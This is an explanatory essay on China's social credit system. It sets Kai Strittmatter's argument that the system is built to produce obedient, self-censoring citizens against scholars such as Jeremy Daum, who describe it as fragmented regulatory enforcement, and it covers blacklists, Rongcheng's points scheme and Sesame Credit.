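# Kai Strittmatter on China's social credit system as a tool of control

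## What the social credit system is, and how Strittmatter came to write about it

"Social credit system" is the Chinese government's umbrella term for policies that record and publish how "trustworthy" people, firms and public bodies are, and reward or punish them accordingly. The German journalist Kai Strittmatter, in *Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur* (2018; in English *We Have Been Harmonized*), presents the system as a means of producing obedient citizens. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum and other specialists argue that Western accounts of this kind make it look more unified, more automated and more concerned with scoring individuals than it is. The term covers several quite different arrangements, so following the dispute requires some knowledge of the policies.

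### The problems behind it

MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, found in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* that official documents use the Chinese term for "credit" with meanings ranging from financial creditworthiness to obedience to the law to plain honesty. The financial meaning came first. In the early 1990s officials wanted to develop personal banking, but it was difficult to lend to people and small businesses with no documented financial history, especially in the countryside.

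Weak credit records were part of a wider problem, which Knight (2025) describes in *Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral thesis on the system's origins. Market reform had led hundreds of millions of people to move and trade with strangers while regulators and courts were still developing. Counterfeits, petty fraud and tainted medicine became common. In the best-known case, in 2008, melamine in infant formula killed six babies and put 54,000 others in hospital; the scandal implicated 22 private companies and many officials. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had begun working on a remedy in the late 1990s, borrowing from foreign credit-based economies. They reasoned that a central record of past behaviour would help others predict risk, and that people who knew about the record would have a reason to behave well, or at least to put things right quickly.

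In China, a creditor could win a court case and still not get the money. Liu Guixiang, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, put the number of cases with unsatisfied judgments at 3.4 million in 2013 and 4.8 million in 2015, and complained of litigants who hid or transferred their property. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors* (2016), a post on a blog about China's top court, gives his figures but cautions that scholars disagree over whether enforcing judgments in China really is so difficult.

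### The 2014 plan

By the early 2010s the government had expanded the project from finance to all of these ills. The main statement of this wider ambition is the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System*, which China's cabinet, the State Council (2014), released in June of that year. State media presented the plan as a clean-up. Yin (2014) opens *Credit Will Speak*, an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, with fake products, unsafe food and under-the-table deals, and offers the plan as the authorities' answer to them.

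According to the plan, food scandals, tax evasion, counterfeiting and academic fraud continue despite repeated bans because records are full of gaps and the penalties for breaking trust are too light. By 2020 the government was to have basic laws and standards, a credit information system covering all of society, and working mechanisms of reward and punishment. The measures are grouped under government, commerce, society and the courts.

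The State Council puts government first, calling honesty in official business the "crux" of the whole system. Local governments must honour their promises and contracts, and their superiors must assess them on whether they do. Each civil servant gets a file recording annual evaluations and any breaches of law or discipline, and this file counts towards promotion.

The provisions for firms cover mining safety, food, drugs, tax, construction, advertising and other sectors. They usually call for a record of each firm's violations, a blacklist for the worst offenders, and exclusion from some market or benefit. Suppliers with a bad record, for instance, temporarily lose access to government contracts. The provisions for the courts aim for more openness about cases and a higher rate of enforced judgments.

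The plan says less about individuals, but it calls for credit records on every person in the country, with priority for certain occupations, including lawyers, accountants, doctors, teachers, journalists, tour guides and vets. The records are to include traffic offences, and people who cheat to get social housing are to go on a blacklist. The authorities are also to evaluate internet users' online behaviour, record a credit rank for them, and blacklist those guilty of online fraud or "rumourmongering". China Daily (2014) reported that the government would use identity-card numbers for individuals and assign each organisation its own number so that departments could match their records.

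Two other features of the plan matter for Strittmatter's account. First, departments and regions were to share penalties, so that those who break trust "meet with difficulty at every step". Second, the plan had a moral aim. The State Council wanted trustworthiness to become one of the "conscious norms of action among all the people", and it ordered school lessons, media campaigns and model citizens to that end. The plan also provides for objections, complaints and the repair of minor past lapses, though mostly through rules still to be written. Much of the rest was also left to ministries and local governments, which were to draft their own regulations and run their own trials. In December 2016, the State Council (2016) issued further guidance on individuals, calling for better recording of personal credit, starting with real-name registration.

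### Compliance files, blacklists, points and private scores

What officials and companies then built comes in four main forms.

The largest is a set of government files on legal compliance. Knight describes databases run by a division of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, with counterparts in the provinces and cities. Other agencies keep files for their own fields, and MERICS counts 47 institutions involved in shaping the system. The files cover individuals, companies, social organisations and government bodies (Communist Party organisations are exempt), but companies are the main target. A company's file holds basic registration details, permits, administrative penalties, any irregularities, and its place on any blacklist or "red list", which names the well-behaved. Files on individuals focus on debts and major violations of law. Much of this is public,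 so a business can look up a prospective partner before signing anything. Regulators use the files to decide whom to favour with simpler procedures and whom to watch more closely. The central bank runs a separate credit reference centre for banks, which holds the sort of loan history familiar in other countries.

Blacklists are for serious cases. Courts and agencies compile them for particular kinds of violation, and each list has its own grounds for entry. Several minor offences can together count as a major one. When a company is listed, its legal representative and the people directly responsible for the violation can also face penalties. Some entries lapse after a set time, while others stay until the offender goes through "credit repair". Being listed brings publicity and, since 2013, joint punishment, under which agencies sign agreements to penalise one another's offenders. Knight gives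 the example of a firm at fault in a minor food safety case that then cannot get finance, government contracts or planning approval.

Points schemes are run locally, with a city government awarding and deducting points for residents' conduct. In Rongcheng, on the Shandong coast, residents lose points for littering and earn them for caring for aged parents. A resident's total or grade brings benefits or penalties within that locality. Some local pilots worked differently. *Central Planning, Local Experiments* (Ohlberg, Ahmed and Lang, 2017) describes one in Luzhou that monitored liquor makers and another in Zhengzhou that replaced a debtor's dial tone with a shaming announcement.

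Sesame Credit is a private, voluntary score that Ant Financial, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, runs for its own users. It combines financial and non-financial information. Ohlberg and colleagues cite an investigative article about hackers who, for a fee, falsified users' profiles by adding houses, an expensive car or a degree from an elite university. This suggests what users thought would count, though the falsified details had not been shown to add more than a few points. A good score can bring commercial rewards, such as renting a flat without a deposit. In 2017 Ohlberg and colleagues treated such private scores as part of the broader social credit system, whereas the later study by MERICS describes them as independent of it. Sesame Credit has had at least one link to the wider system. According to China Justice Observer's *How Does China's System of Dishonest Judgment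 Debtors Operate?* (2019), the high court of Zhejiang province agreed in September 2016 to supply Sesame Credit with data on people who had defied court judgments, for use in its scoring.

### How the court debtor list works

The blacklist most likely to affect an ordinary person is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have not complied with a court judgment. It predates the 2014 plan. Beijing Review (2013) reported that the rules took effect on 1 October 2013.

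The process starts with a judgment that the losing party has not obeyed. The court sends a notice ordering payment by a certain date. If the date passes, the court may impose an order limiting the debtor's spending. Li (2019), in *Restriction on High-level Consumption in China*, sets out what the order forbids:

- flights, soft sleepers on ordinary trains, any seat on the fastest class of high-speed train, and first class on the next fastest;
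- star-rated hotels, nightclubs, golf courses and holidays;
- buying property, renovating a home luxuriously, or buying a car that the debtor's business does not need;
- sending children to expensive private schools;
- costly insurance and investment products.

Debtors may still buy a hard seat on a slow train, or second class on some faster ones. The principle is that they should pay their creditors before they spend money on luxuries.

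Failure to pay is enough to trigger this order, but not to put a debtor on the blacklist, which is separate. China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) gives six grounds for listing: refusing to comply when able to; obstructing enforcement with forged evidence, violence or threats; evading enforcement through sham lawsuits or hidden assets; breaking the rules on declaring property; violating the spending order; and refusing without good reason to carry out a settlement. A debtor who can pay but has not will still stay off the list if the court already holds enough of the debtor's property or has received sufficient guarantees.

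Once the court lists someone, it publishes their name, sex, age and identity-card number, what they owe under the judgment, and what they did to be listed. Anyone can search the database.

Joint punishment begins when the court passes a defaulter's name to its partner bodies. Some months after the list opened, when it held 55,920 names, the court signed an agreement with the national railway company and six central departments, the South China Morning Post reported in *China's high court orders blanket ban to deny debt defaulters jobs*. The agreement restricted access to flights, soft sleepers, loans and executive posts. High-speed trains were added in July 2015, and the same limits applied to the legal representatives and chief executives of defaulting companies, according to China Daily's *China bars defaulters from taking high-speed trains* (2015). By early 2016 the agreement took in 44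 central bodies, including the court. Each applies the penalty within its own field, for example by blocking a company directorship or a bid for a public contract. Meng Xiang, then the official in charge of enforcing verdicts, told China Daily (2016) that the aim was to make defaulters "feel inconvenienced in every aspect of their lives".

When a listed debtor tries to buy a plane ticket, the airline's booking system displays a message that it cannot create the order. A debtor who somehow obtains a ticket may still be stopped at airport security. Restrictions on schooling have been more contentious. In July 2018 a district court in Hengshui, in Hebei province, proposed that seven private schools turn away the children of listed debtors and make those already enrolled leave or move to state schools. Some people supported the court, while others objected that a parent's debt should not affect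 a child's education.

How long a name stays on the list depends on the ground for listing. Someone who can comply but refuses stays on indefinitely. The other five grounds carry two years, and the court can add one to three more for serious violence or for combining several kinds of misconduct. Paying is the surest way off, and the court may remove a debtor early for paying voluntarily or correcting the misconduct. It also removes an indefinitely listed debtor when the two sides have carried out a settlement, when it approves a creditor's request, when it suspends enforcement after a bankruptcy, or when it has given up on enforcement and repeated searches still find no property. A debtor can have the spending order lifted separately by paying, giving the court a guarantee, or getting the creditor's consent.

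Other databases can be slow to record that the court has removed someone's name from its list. In 2016 the central bank's branch in Jiangsu province handled nine objections to its credit records, most of them about court listings. The complainants said that they had paid and that the Supreme People's Court had already removed their names. Such objections took 35 days on average to resolve.

### Strittmatter and his book

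Strittmatter was in Beijing while most of this was taking shape. Born in 1965, he studied sinology in Munich, Xi'an and Taipei. He reported from China for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* from 1997 to 2005 and, after seven years in Turkey, again from 2012 until October 2018. The Munich publisher Piper published the German edition of his book that same month and a revised one in 2020. Old Street Publishing published the British edition, *We have been harmonised*, in June 2019, and HarperCollins published the American one, *We Have Been Harmonized*, in 2020. The book covers social credit in one chapter, "Der neue Mensch" ("The New Man"), and also deals with propaganda, censorship and artificial intelligence. Because the book first came out more than a year before the plan's target date, much of that chapter describes a system that was still being planned. In *Every Single One of Them Is at the Mercy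 of the CCP*, a December 2018 interview with Zwald for Asia Society Switzerland, Strittmatter said that nobody yet knew exactly how the system would look in 2020.

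## Strittmatter's case that the system is built to produce obedient citizens

Strittmatter summarizes his argument in the book's preface. From 2020, he writes, the system is "intended to record every action and transaction", with algorithms producing compliant subjects who censor themselves. This describes a plan, as does the subtitle of the social credit chapter, in which big data and a social credit system are to ("sollen") give birth to the "braven Untertanen", the obedient subject a monarch might wish for. The chapter comes between one on how the Party is updating its rule with artificial intelligence and one on how dictatorship warps people's souls, and it is where his account moves from watching people to changing them.

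Strittmatter also describes the points scheme in Rongcheng, the national blacklists, an app in Shanghai and Sesame Credit, all of which already existed when he wrote. In interviews he distinguished these from the national system still to come. In late 2019 he told getAbstract, in *We Can No Longer Afford the Naivety When It Comes to China*, that regions were testing various systems and that the national one was due the following year, but he could not yet say which pilot would prevail. The target date had passed by January 2021, when he told the American radio programme Fresh Air that social credit was "not yet a nationwide system", although the blacklists were already national. KERA News (2021) and GPB both published that interview.

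### Rongcheng

Strittmatter's most detailed evidence comes from Rongcheng, which he visited for the book. He told getAbstract that the city's points scheme had long been the Party's favourite among the pilots. He called Rongcheng a large laboratory that evaluates every citizen around the clock.

Residents start with 1,000 points. In the GPB interview, Strittmatter explained that someone with more than 1,050 can be an AAA citizen, while those who lose points move down through the lower grades to D, which means fewer than 599 points and marks them as dishonest. *Social-Credit-System* (Rottenfußer, 2023), a polemic that likens Germany's Covid restrictions to China's controls, quotes the German edition of his book. According to these second-hand quotations, a resident with 1,050 points or more is a "model of honesty", a total below 849 triggers a warning level, and anyone below 599 becomes an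 "object of significant surveillance".

Many of the ways to gain points are ordinary good deeds. In the interview on GPB, Strittmatter mentioned donating blood or bone marrow and helping a neighbour's children with their lessons. He also met a woman who received five points for lending a basement room to the local choir, which sang revolutionary songs. A review of the book in Diplomatic Courier (2021) lists similar rules from neighbourhoods with their own scoring systems: five points for helping elderly neighbours, five for hosting a socialist conversation at home, and five off for not separating rubbish.

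Residents lose points for jaywalking, downloading pirated material and letting a dog foul the lawn. Strittmatter granted that people elsewhere would also disapprove of many of these things and might think them worth punishing. He objected that the scheme "goes much further" and becomes political, since residents can also lose points for endangering "social harmony" online. He had told getAbstract in 2019 that the heaviest deductions in Rongcheng were for online comments criticising the Party and for taking part in "illegal religious activities". In the same interview he said that a person's contacts also affected their score, and that people lost points for buying more alcohol than average.

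Petitioning is another political reason for a low rating. In China people with a grievance can take it to a government office, often bypassing the local officials they blame. Strittmatter's hosts in Rongcheng told him that anyone who petitions a government department goes into the lowest category, according to *Our future tech dystopia begins in China*, The China Project's November 2020 review of the book. Residents in that category have trouble getting credit, using public transport and finding places for their children at good schools. His hosts, who were enthusiastic about the scheme, also told him that residents had begun filming one another's misdemeanours.

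The officials he met were proud of its effect on behaviour. In passages quoted by Rottenfußer, a Director Huang recalls that people in Rongcheng used to drive through red lights all the time and pay the fines with a shrug. Huang says nobody dares to do so any more, because their rating would slip. Dong Jiangang, a neighbourhood Party secretary, tells Strittmatter that people once knew no limits and that morality has now returned. A large notice board outside Dong's office lists the "trust-breakers". Their offences include leaving dog mess behind and tipping water outside the door in winter, while residents who shovel snow get a favourable mention.

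Dong attributes the board's effect mostly to social pressure rather than official penalties. He says neighbours whisper about people who have lost a lot of points and point them out as Bs or Cs, which hurts their sense of honour. Sometimes officials can frighten people just by warning them that a downgrade is coming. Dong adds that many parents ask about a prospective son-in-law's score before a wedding. The book also describes a cartoon from a Chinese newspaper in which a woman turns down a suitor's flowers because she has seen his photograph on the neighbourhood's video wall of people who never pay their debts.

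Strittmatter saw public shaming in other cities as part of the same approach. In the Fresh Air interview on GPB, he described crossings in Shenzhen and Shenyang where cameras recognise jaywalkers. A huge billboard shows a jaywalker's face, name and part of their identity number while they are still in the middle of the road.

### Blacklists, firms and Sesame Credit

Strittmatter regarded the blacklists as the part of the system that was active nationwide. In the GPB interview, he said people go on a blacklist "because your social credit is down" and then face limits on travel, hotels and schooling. He said that in 2018 blacklisting had stopped more than 17 million people from flying.

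He had given getAbstract a different figure for the same year, saying that people on the Supreme People's Court's list because of an insufficient ranking had been refused international plane tickets more than 20 million times. Unlike the smaller figure, which is a count of people, this is a count of refusals. He also said the list had recently been connected directly to the social credit systems. In both interviews he presented a low score as the reason for being listed, and so described the court's list as a way of enforcing the scores.

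Strittmatter told getAbstract that even the slightest deviation from the norm can lead to a dramatic downgrading of companies and institutions such as NGOs, as well as individuals. He said that environmental, religious and civil rights groups had formed outside the Party's control under Xi's predecessors, and that Xi had since reversed this opening. Rating organisations as well as their members fits the Party's wider effort to regain control.

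Strittmatter uses Sesame Credit as an example of a company that judges character from shopping and friendships. According to the excerpts from his book that Rottenfußer reproduces, its scores range from 350 to 950, and the criteria include a user's ability to repay debts, "behavioural preferences" and personal networks. Li Yingyun, the project's technical director, said that someone who plays video games for ten hours a day would probably count as unproductive, whereas someone who often buys nappies would probably count as a parent with a greater sense of responsibility.

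Friends' scores also affect a user's own Sesame Credit score, and Strittmatter draws the lesson that users should keep away from friends with poor ratings. He reports that users of the dating site Baihe advertise their high scores. He told getAbstract that Sesame Credit was a private project, but he used it to illustrate the same kind of judgement he had found in Rongcheng.

Strittmatter found an official version in an app called "Honest Shanghai". According to Rottenfußer's account of the book, the app holds more than 5,000 pieces of data on each citizen and sorts people into good and bad. Giving blood counts as good and dodging fares as bad. The rewards are modest, such as borrowing books from the public library without a deposit.

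### What officials told him the system was for

Strittmatter bases much of his claim about the system's purpose on what its officials and advisers told him. An official in Rongcheng said the goal was to bring people into line with a norm. In the passage that Rottenfußer quotes, the official added that once everyone behaves accordingly, society will "automatically" be stable and harmonious. Strittmatter made the same point in his 2018 interview with Zwald, where he quoted a cadre (a Party or government official) who wanted to "standardize people".

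A Peking University professor who advised on the system described it to Strittmatter as a larger, all-embracing version of the Schufa, the agency that rates Germans' creditworthiness. Paying debts on time is important, the professor said, but so is how people treat their parents and spouse and whether they keep to moral rules, because all of this reveals how trustworthy they are. The professor asked Strittmatter to imagine a world that rewards good people and punishes bad ones.

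The China Project also reports that a Peking University professor and adviser, apparently the same person, told Strittmatter that a central national database could be "dangerous" for citizens' privacy, though the adviser was also "excited" to be taking part in a pioneering project. The admission is useful to Strittmatter's case because it comes from a supporter.

Strittmatter told Zwald that probably the scariest statement he had heard about social credit came from the woman in charge of the system in Shanghai. At the end of his interview with her, she asked him to stop dwelling on sanctions and to imagine meeting her again in a few years. By then, she said, nobody would mention the system, because "nobody will even have harmful thoughts anymore" and nobody would break trust. She said the authorities would then have reached their goal.

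### From scores to self-censorship

Strittmatter argues first that the Party decides what "trustworthy" means. In a system of law, he told getAbstract, the state can penalise people only if they break a binding rule, whereas in China they can fall in the rankings without breaking any law. Algorithms programmed by the Party determine case by case what is positive and correct, and they punish "political sins" as well as fraud. The Party can therefore change the standard whenever it likes. Because the official idea of trust covers morals as well as money, as the Peking University professor explained, there is no obvious limit to the conduct it might include.

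The Party then rewards those who meet the standard and punishes those who don't. Strittmatter liked to cite the official formula that the trustworthy should "roam freely under the sky" while the untrustworthy "can no longer take a step". The penalties affect daily life, including travel, credit, schools and, if Dong is right, marriage. According to a passage from the book that Rottenfußer quotes, individuals, firms and organisations become "walking sets of data", and the government collects and evaluates the data they constantly produce. It can then use incentives and punishments to steer citizens, the economy and society.

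People also do not know what the authorities have noticed. Strittmatter gave getAbstract the example of a person who posts a critical comment and finds the next day that they cannot get through the turnstile at the high-speed railway station, and "you may not even know why". The only safe course is to avoid anything that might be punished, so people censor themselves and their neighbours in advance.

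Chinese people know this uncertainty from their phones. In the interview on GPB, Strittmatter said that they feel the state's presence when words or whole sentences vanish from their messages on WeChat, the app that many use for chatting, payments and much else. Two of his friends had arranged on WeChat to attend a poetry reading in Beijing in support of the Hong Kong protesters. Police arrested them on the way there, and Strittmatter thought it was clear that the police had learned of the plan from the messages.

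Strittmatter used the panopticon to explain why uncertainty should produce obedience. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed this prison in the late 18th century so that guards in a central tower could look into any cell, but prisoners could not see whether anyone was looking. They therefore had to behave as if someone always was. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later made the design a model of modern power. Strittmatter's book quotes Foucault's line that "the perfection of power should tend to render its actual exercise unnecessary". Strittmatter told Zwald that Bentham's prison was never fully built, "but now might just be the time". In Literary Hub's *Kai Strittmatter on Life in China’s Surveillance State* (2020), the interviewer Andrew Keen asked whether the panopticon accurately described the social credit system in particular, and Strittmatter replied that it was "a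 big part of it".

The surveillance therefore does not need to work as well as the authorities claim. In 2018 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, boasted that the national camera network, Skynet, could identify any of China's 1.4 billion people within a second. Strittmatter told Zwald that he did not believe the claim, but he thought it mattered little whether it was true, because people who believe they are always watched will control themselves even when nobody is watching. This is his idea of internalised control, which he usually described as people becoming their own policemen.

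Strittmatter told getAbstract that terror had mostly moved into the background, but everyone still knows what the state is capable of. Show trials with sentences of 20 or 30 years remind them, and are effective because they are arbitrary and anyone could be a target. But the Party no longer needs violence every day, as Stalin and Mao did. He told Literary Hub that this made for a "much smarter form of totalitarianism", in which people carry the instruments of surveillance with them, even to bed. Religions had relied on an all-seeing eye for thousands of years, he said, and authoritarian governments had tried to, but now "it actually might work".

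The chapter title, "The New Man", refers to the communist aim, held by Lenin and then Mao, of remaking human beings to suit the new society. Strittmatter argued to Zwald that the Party had returned to this project under the name of the "honest" or "trustworthy" man. Such a person has perfected self-control and self-censorship and acts as their own guardian. He said social credit was only one part of the apparatus for producing such a person, but it showed the Party's intention especially well. The reviewer in Diplomatic Courier takes the "new man" as the theme of the whole book and contends that the Soviet Union lacked the technology to complete what China can now attempt.

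Strittmatter's most ambitious argument is that control limits what people are able to think. He cites the sociologist Sun Liping, who holds that people who have internalised control cannot ask certain questions, because these "lie outside your realm of experience and powers of imagination". The China Project recounts that Strittmatter also interviewed a Beijing high school teacher whose students knew how to get around the internet censors, but did so to follow celebrities. When they came across foreign accounts of Chinese history, they looked at the teacher helplessly because they had no background knowledge to connect them with.

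Strittmatter did not think most people experienced the system as oppression. He told getAbstract that many Chinese support social credit because they accept the Party's message that it makes people and companies more honest and punishes swindlers. On Fresh Air, he attributed this support partly to censorship and the lack of any tradition of public debate about privacy. In the GPB version of the interview, he also acknowledged that the government's promises of convenience and safety had some substance, saying it was probably true that a passenger could now leave a handbag on a bus and nobody would dare to take it.

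## The scholars' case that Western accounts misdescribe the system

Strittmatter relied largely on what officials and residents told him. Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center who has lived in China, spent much of 2017 and 2018 reading and translating social credit rules. He also founded China Law Translate, a site for translations of Chinese law. In November 2018, The China Project quoted his conclusion that the rules amounted to "pretty mundane regulatory law with only a few new wrinkles".

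### Daum's reading of the rules

In China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018), a two-part interview, Daum said that "social credit" was probably just a working name for many different systems. He described three main parts: financial credit reporting, the files and blacklists that agencies use to enforce their own rules, and a campaign of moral education. His example of the moral campaign was a photograph of three "model families" displayed near his home, who he guessed "probably got a fruit basket or something". Daum called the three parts "very siloed", but because they share a label, people assume that a blacklisting or a bad debt feeds into a general judgement of character.

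Daum used food companies to explain why the enforcement part files existing government records under a single number. A firm caught selling unsafe products used to register under a new name and carry on, but a record tied to both the company and its managers makes that harder. In his essay *Untrustworthy* (2019), published on the German legal site Verfassungsblog, he acknowledged that this could make people easier to track, but argued that it "does not really expand the scope of government data collection".

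Daum also found that social credit had created no new obligations. People get onto a blacklist by breaking the existing rules of a particular field, often after an agency has formally penalised them. He gave the no-fly list as an example. A passenger who fights with staff at the boarding gate can end up on it, but the aviation authority could already ban such people. Someone who has not paid a fine for a securities violation can also end up on it, through joint punishment. That ban is meant to pressure the person to pay, and paying the fine lifts it. Daum wrote in 2019 that restrictions on buying plane tickets and other expensive goods are otherwise essentially limited to the court debtor list.

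Daum found no mention of the famous score in the 2014 plan or in any other high-level legal document. Even the central bank's personal credit report was a list of debts and assets with no total. A few dozen regions had points schemes, which he classed as moral education. He wrote that residents lost points only for breaking legal obligations, and that the effects were trivial compared with the ordinary penalties. A drunk driver, for example, has more to fear from the criminal sentence than from a lower score. In 2018 he said he had found small rewards for high scorers, and no consequences for low scorers except perhaps shame.

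Daum (2021), in *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, described social credit as a "bureaucratic interface" for existing legal and regulatory systems. He argued that it adds new ways of enforcing the law but cannot make rules of its own. Two draft directories from the State Council's General Office, one of the data that agencies may record and one of the penalties they may impose, seemed to him to confirm this reading, since they require a legal basis for all data collection and every punishment. If he is right, Strittmatter's claim that people can fall in the rankings without breaking any law does not describe the system as the central government has designed it. The directories are weaker evidence of what local officials had been doing before, since a government may spell out such a requirement because some officials had ignored it.

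### How the mistake arose

Daum traces much of the confusion to Sesame Credit. The central bank had allowed eight companies with large stores of data, including Alibaba's affiliate and its rival Tencent, to try developing personal credit scores. Sesame Credit's early publicity promised that big data would reveal who was trustworthy. None of the eight received a licence. Daum said Sesame Credit judged people on their use of the company's own products, which was a conflict of interest and a poor guide to whether they would repay a loan. Ohlberg and colleagues reported that the central bank also objected to weak privacy protection and the collection of irrelevant data. By 2018 Daum considered Sesame Credit little more than a loyalty scheme, yet people who knew it was private still took it for a trial run of a government score.

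The "Honest Shanghai" app, a local experiment that Strittmatter describes, is voluntary and carries no penalties. Daum pointed out that Shanghai's full social credit regulation doesn't mention the app or any score. He called the app "a publicity stunt at worst, an educational device at best". The court debtor list has severe penalties and affects many individuals, and Daum said that people often mistake it for the whole system.

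Other accounts treat police surveillance as part of the system. In Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!*, Daum, appearing with Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium, traced the myth of the score to the assumptions that the system is mainly about individuals, draws on the surveillance apparatus, and depends on the latest big-data technology. But most of the legislation concerns companies, and he saw no indication that government bodies were pooling surveillance data for social credit. Under the rules, officials must submit the records in ordinary spreadsheets.

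Readers of the 2014 plan also mistook its target date, 2020, for a launch date. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese law and governance at Leiden University, said in Asia Society's *The Social Credit System* that 2020 was "just about seeing some preliminary results" and that the system would look much the same afterwards.

The scholars also offer explanations for the story's popularity. In The Spectator's *Mythbusting the social credit system*, Daum says Western coverage is really "coverage of us, seen through a mirror of China". Creemers agrees, but adds that some of the fears are warranted. According to the headline of a 2023 interview in MERICS's *China Essentials*, the institute's analyst Vincent Brussee argues that the myths spread because they confirm our prejudices.

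### Why Daum thinks the mistake does harm

In a 2019 essay, Daum replied to Reijers, a scholar who had defined social credit systems by their tracking, scoring and game-like rewards and punishments. Daum doubted that China's system met this definition. He also worried that treating China as "a blank slate on which we project hypotheticals" distracts people from worse things, above all the mass detentions in Xinjiang. In 2018 he had said that Xinjiang probably had little to do with social credit, and that it showed the Chinese state already had "very blunt, straightforward tools for control" and did not need to invent new ones. Strittmatter, by contrast, thinks that force has moved into the background because people increasingly control themselves.

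Misdescribing the system can also hide what is wrong with it. If social credit is largely a way of enforcing laws, Daum asked, is the problem the enforcement or unjust laws, such as those limiting speech? He also thought the exaggeration made people in democracies complacent, because when they imagine China as the extreme case, anything less invasive at home looks acceptable and they become less wary of companies that collect their data.

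Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls the score "more bogeyman than reality" and would rather people worried about surveillance that is more invasive, in China and elsewhere. The hosts of an interview for CHRGJ (2021), a human rights centre at New York University, complained that the myths distract from the real dangers of social credit itself.

### What other specialists add, and where they differ

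Brussee mainly adds detail about the technology. He told The Spectator that when officials designed the system in the early 2000s, Chinese government files "were still held in dusty drawers". As late as 2019, while working in China, he had to use a fax machine, the first he had ever seen. The system has no link to the data that shopping and social media companies hold, and Brussee, like Daum, found it aimed mostly at firms. Creemers likewise says that the government's national blacklists use only official data, that a person is either on a list or not, and that the decisions are made by officials rather than by algorithms like those in Strittmatter's preface.

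Several studies stress how poorly the system's parts fit together. Ohlberg and colleagues counted 43 cities and districts that the central government had chosen to experiment, and found Chinese media complaining of "data islands", records that agencies would not or could not share. Knight attributes the system's unevenness to relations between central and local government and to competing bureaucratic interests. Szwajnoch (2025), in *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*, a University of Silesia dissertation, criticises journalists, analysts and some academic articles for dystopian accounts that ran ahead of the research. Its chapter on local scoring treats the schemes as attempts at "solving chosen problems instead of building comprehensive surveillance capabilities". Another section, on the Internet Credit Blacklist, is headed "Lack of interest in execution", which suggests that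 the 2014 plan's provisions on online behaviour are a poor guide to what officials went on to do.

Not all of these scholars share Daum's view that the system is mundane. Creemers sees a political purpose in it. He says morality and governance have always been closely connected in China, and that by 2014 the government wanted to influence how individuals dealt with the state and each other, as well as how they behaved in the market. He calls this paternalism adapted to a market economy. Knight argues that the Party considers information technology essential to "ideological governance", though this vision often clashed with what happened in practice. Both accounts are therefore compatible with Strittmatter's view of what the Party wants.

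Ohlberg and colleagues were much more worried in 2017. They described a planned central store of information that the state could use to monitor people and change their behaviour, and expected digital sensors to supply some of it in real time. They argued that even if only some of the local experiments spread nationwide, the state could make the consequences of defying "whatever policy it wishes to enforce" too severe to risk. They also reported that Rongcheng residents with poor grades faced extra requirements when dealing with government offices. This contradicts Daum's statement that low scores had no consequences, although extra paperwork is much milder than the loss of transport and schooling that Strittmatter's hosts described.

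Two years later Mareike Ohlberg, the lead author, sounded closer to Daum. In a talk for Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, Ohlberg (2019) called the system a policy framework and "an instrument to effectively enforce all existing Chinese laws", though still one piece of a larger "surveillance puzzle". She criticised both the dystopian coverage in German media and the consistently positive coverage in China.

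Other academics remain alarmed. In *From Datafication to Data State*, Cheung and Chen (2022) write of an apparently unprecedented model of data-based control that aims to intervene in every aspect of life that matters to the state, including moral and political ones. Specialists agree much more about how the system is built than about how dangerous it could become.

### What the critics themselves condemn

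Daum does not defend the system. "Better enforcement of bad laws is a problem," he said in 2018, and he could not accept China's legal limits on free speech. Rules requiring real-name registration for phones and internet services also troubled him, because gay people, Christians and anyone with unpopular opinions may need anonymity to avoid persecution. He noted that the social credit rules cover the protection of personal information from outsiders in some detail but barely address protecting it from the government. He also took seriously some people's fear that joint punishment would spread from debtors to other offenders and turn them into outlaws, though he did not think this was happening yet.

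He criticised the court debtor list for treating all judgments alike, so that someone who disobeys an order to apologise, or to visit their mother more often, may face the same restrictions as a polluter who refuses to clean up a disaster. He also disliked the ban on sending debtors' children to private schools. Chinese lawyers, he reported, disagreed over whether the aviation authority has any legal power to keep people off planes because of a court judgment. He blamed bureaucracy for the trouble debtors had finding out why they were on the list and how to get off it.

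Creemers objects most to disproportionate penalties. He says a European football hooligan may be banned from stadiums but can still board a plane, whereas in China breaking the law in one area increasingly brings restrictions everywhere. Many of the academics and lawyers he had spoken to were wary of this, and of scoring people at all.

Ohlberg and colleagues concentrate on shaming. The authorities publish the names, identity numbers and photographs of people on blacklists, and in some cases their home addresses. The shaming phone announcements could apply to people who owed only a few thousand yuan. Rules for repairing a record varied by province and field, and some provinces suggested that volunteering or gifts to charity might count. None of the rules dealt with the lasting damage to the reputations of people publicly shamed for minor offences.

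Daum conceded to Asia Society that "integrity", the moral part of the system, was the most "loosey and vague" of the three, but insisted that officials could punish people only for breaking the law. Asia Society's summary of the discussion adds that uncertainty about the system's reach may be intentional. Strittmatter would probably agree, since he thinks people obey because they cannot tell what the authorities have noticed.

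### How far the criticism applies to Strittmatter

Daum does not mention Strittmatter in the 2018 interviews or the 2019 essay. He does criticise others, including Reijers and Mike Pence, then US vice president, who had called social credit "an Orwellian system". In 2021 he disputed a definition of social credit as using big data to "monitor, shape and rate" individuals' behaviour, which appears in Hoffman's *Managing the State* (2017). *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an article in the *Made in China Journal*, singles out headlines in The Economist such as "China's Digital Dictatorship". Creemers and Brussee, in their interviews, speak of Western writing in general. Ohlberg and colleagues do name Strittmatter, but as a source, citing his 2017 newspaper article "Creating the honest man" for their description of Rongcheng. The criticism is therefore of a genre that includes his account, and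 it fits some of his claims better than others.

The scholars' criticism best fits Strittmatter's account of the blacklists, because he said people were listed because of a low score. Daum had warned in 2018 against this idea of a general blacklist for people whose rating falls too low. The criticism fits less well where Strittmatter called Sesame Credit a private project or said the national system was still to come. The critics' work on databases and legal powers does not refute his evidence about intentions, much of which comes from the officials in charge.

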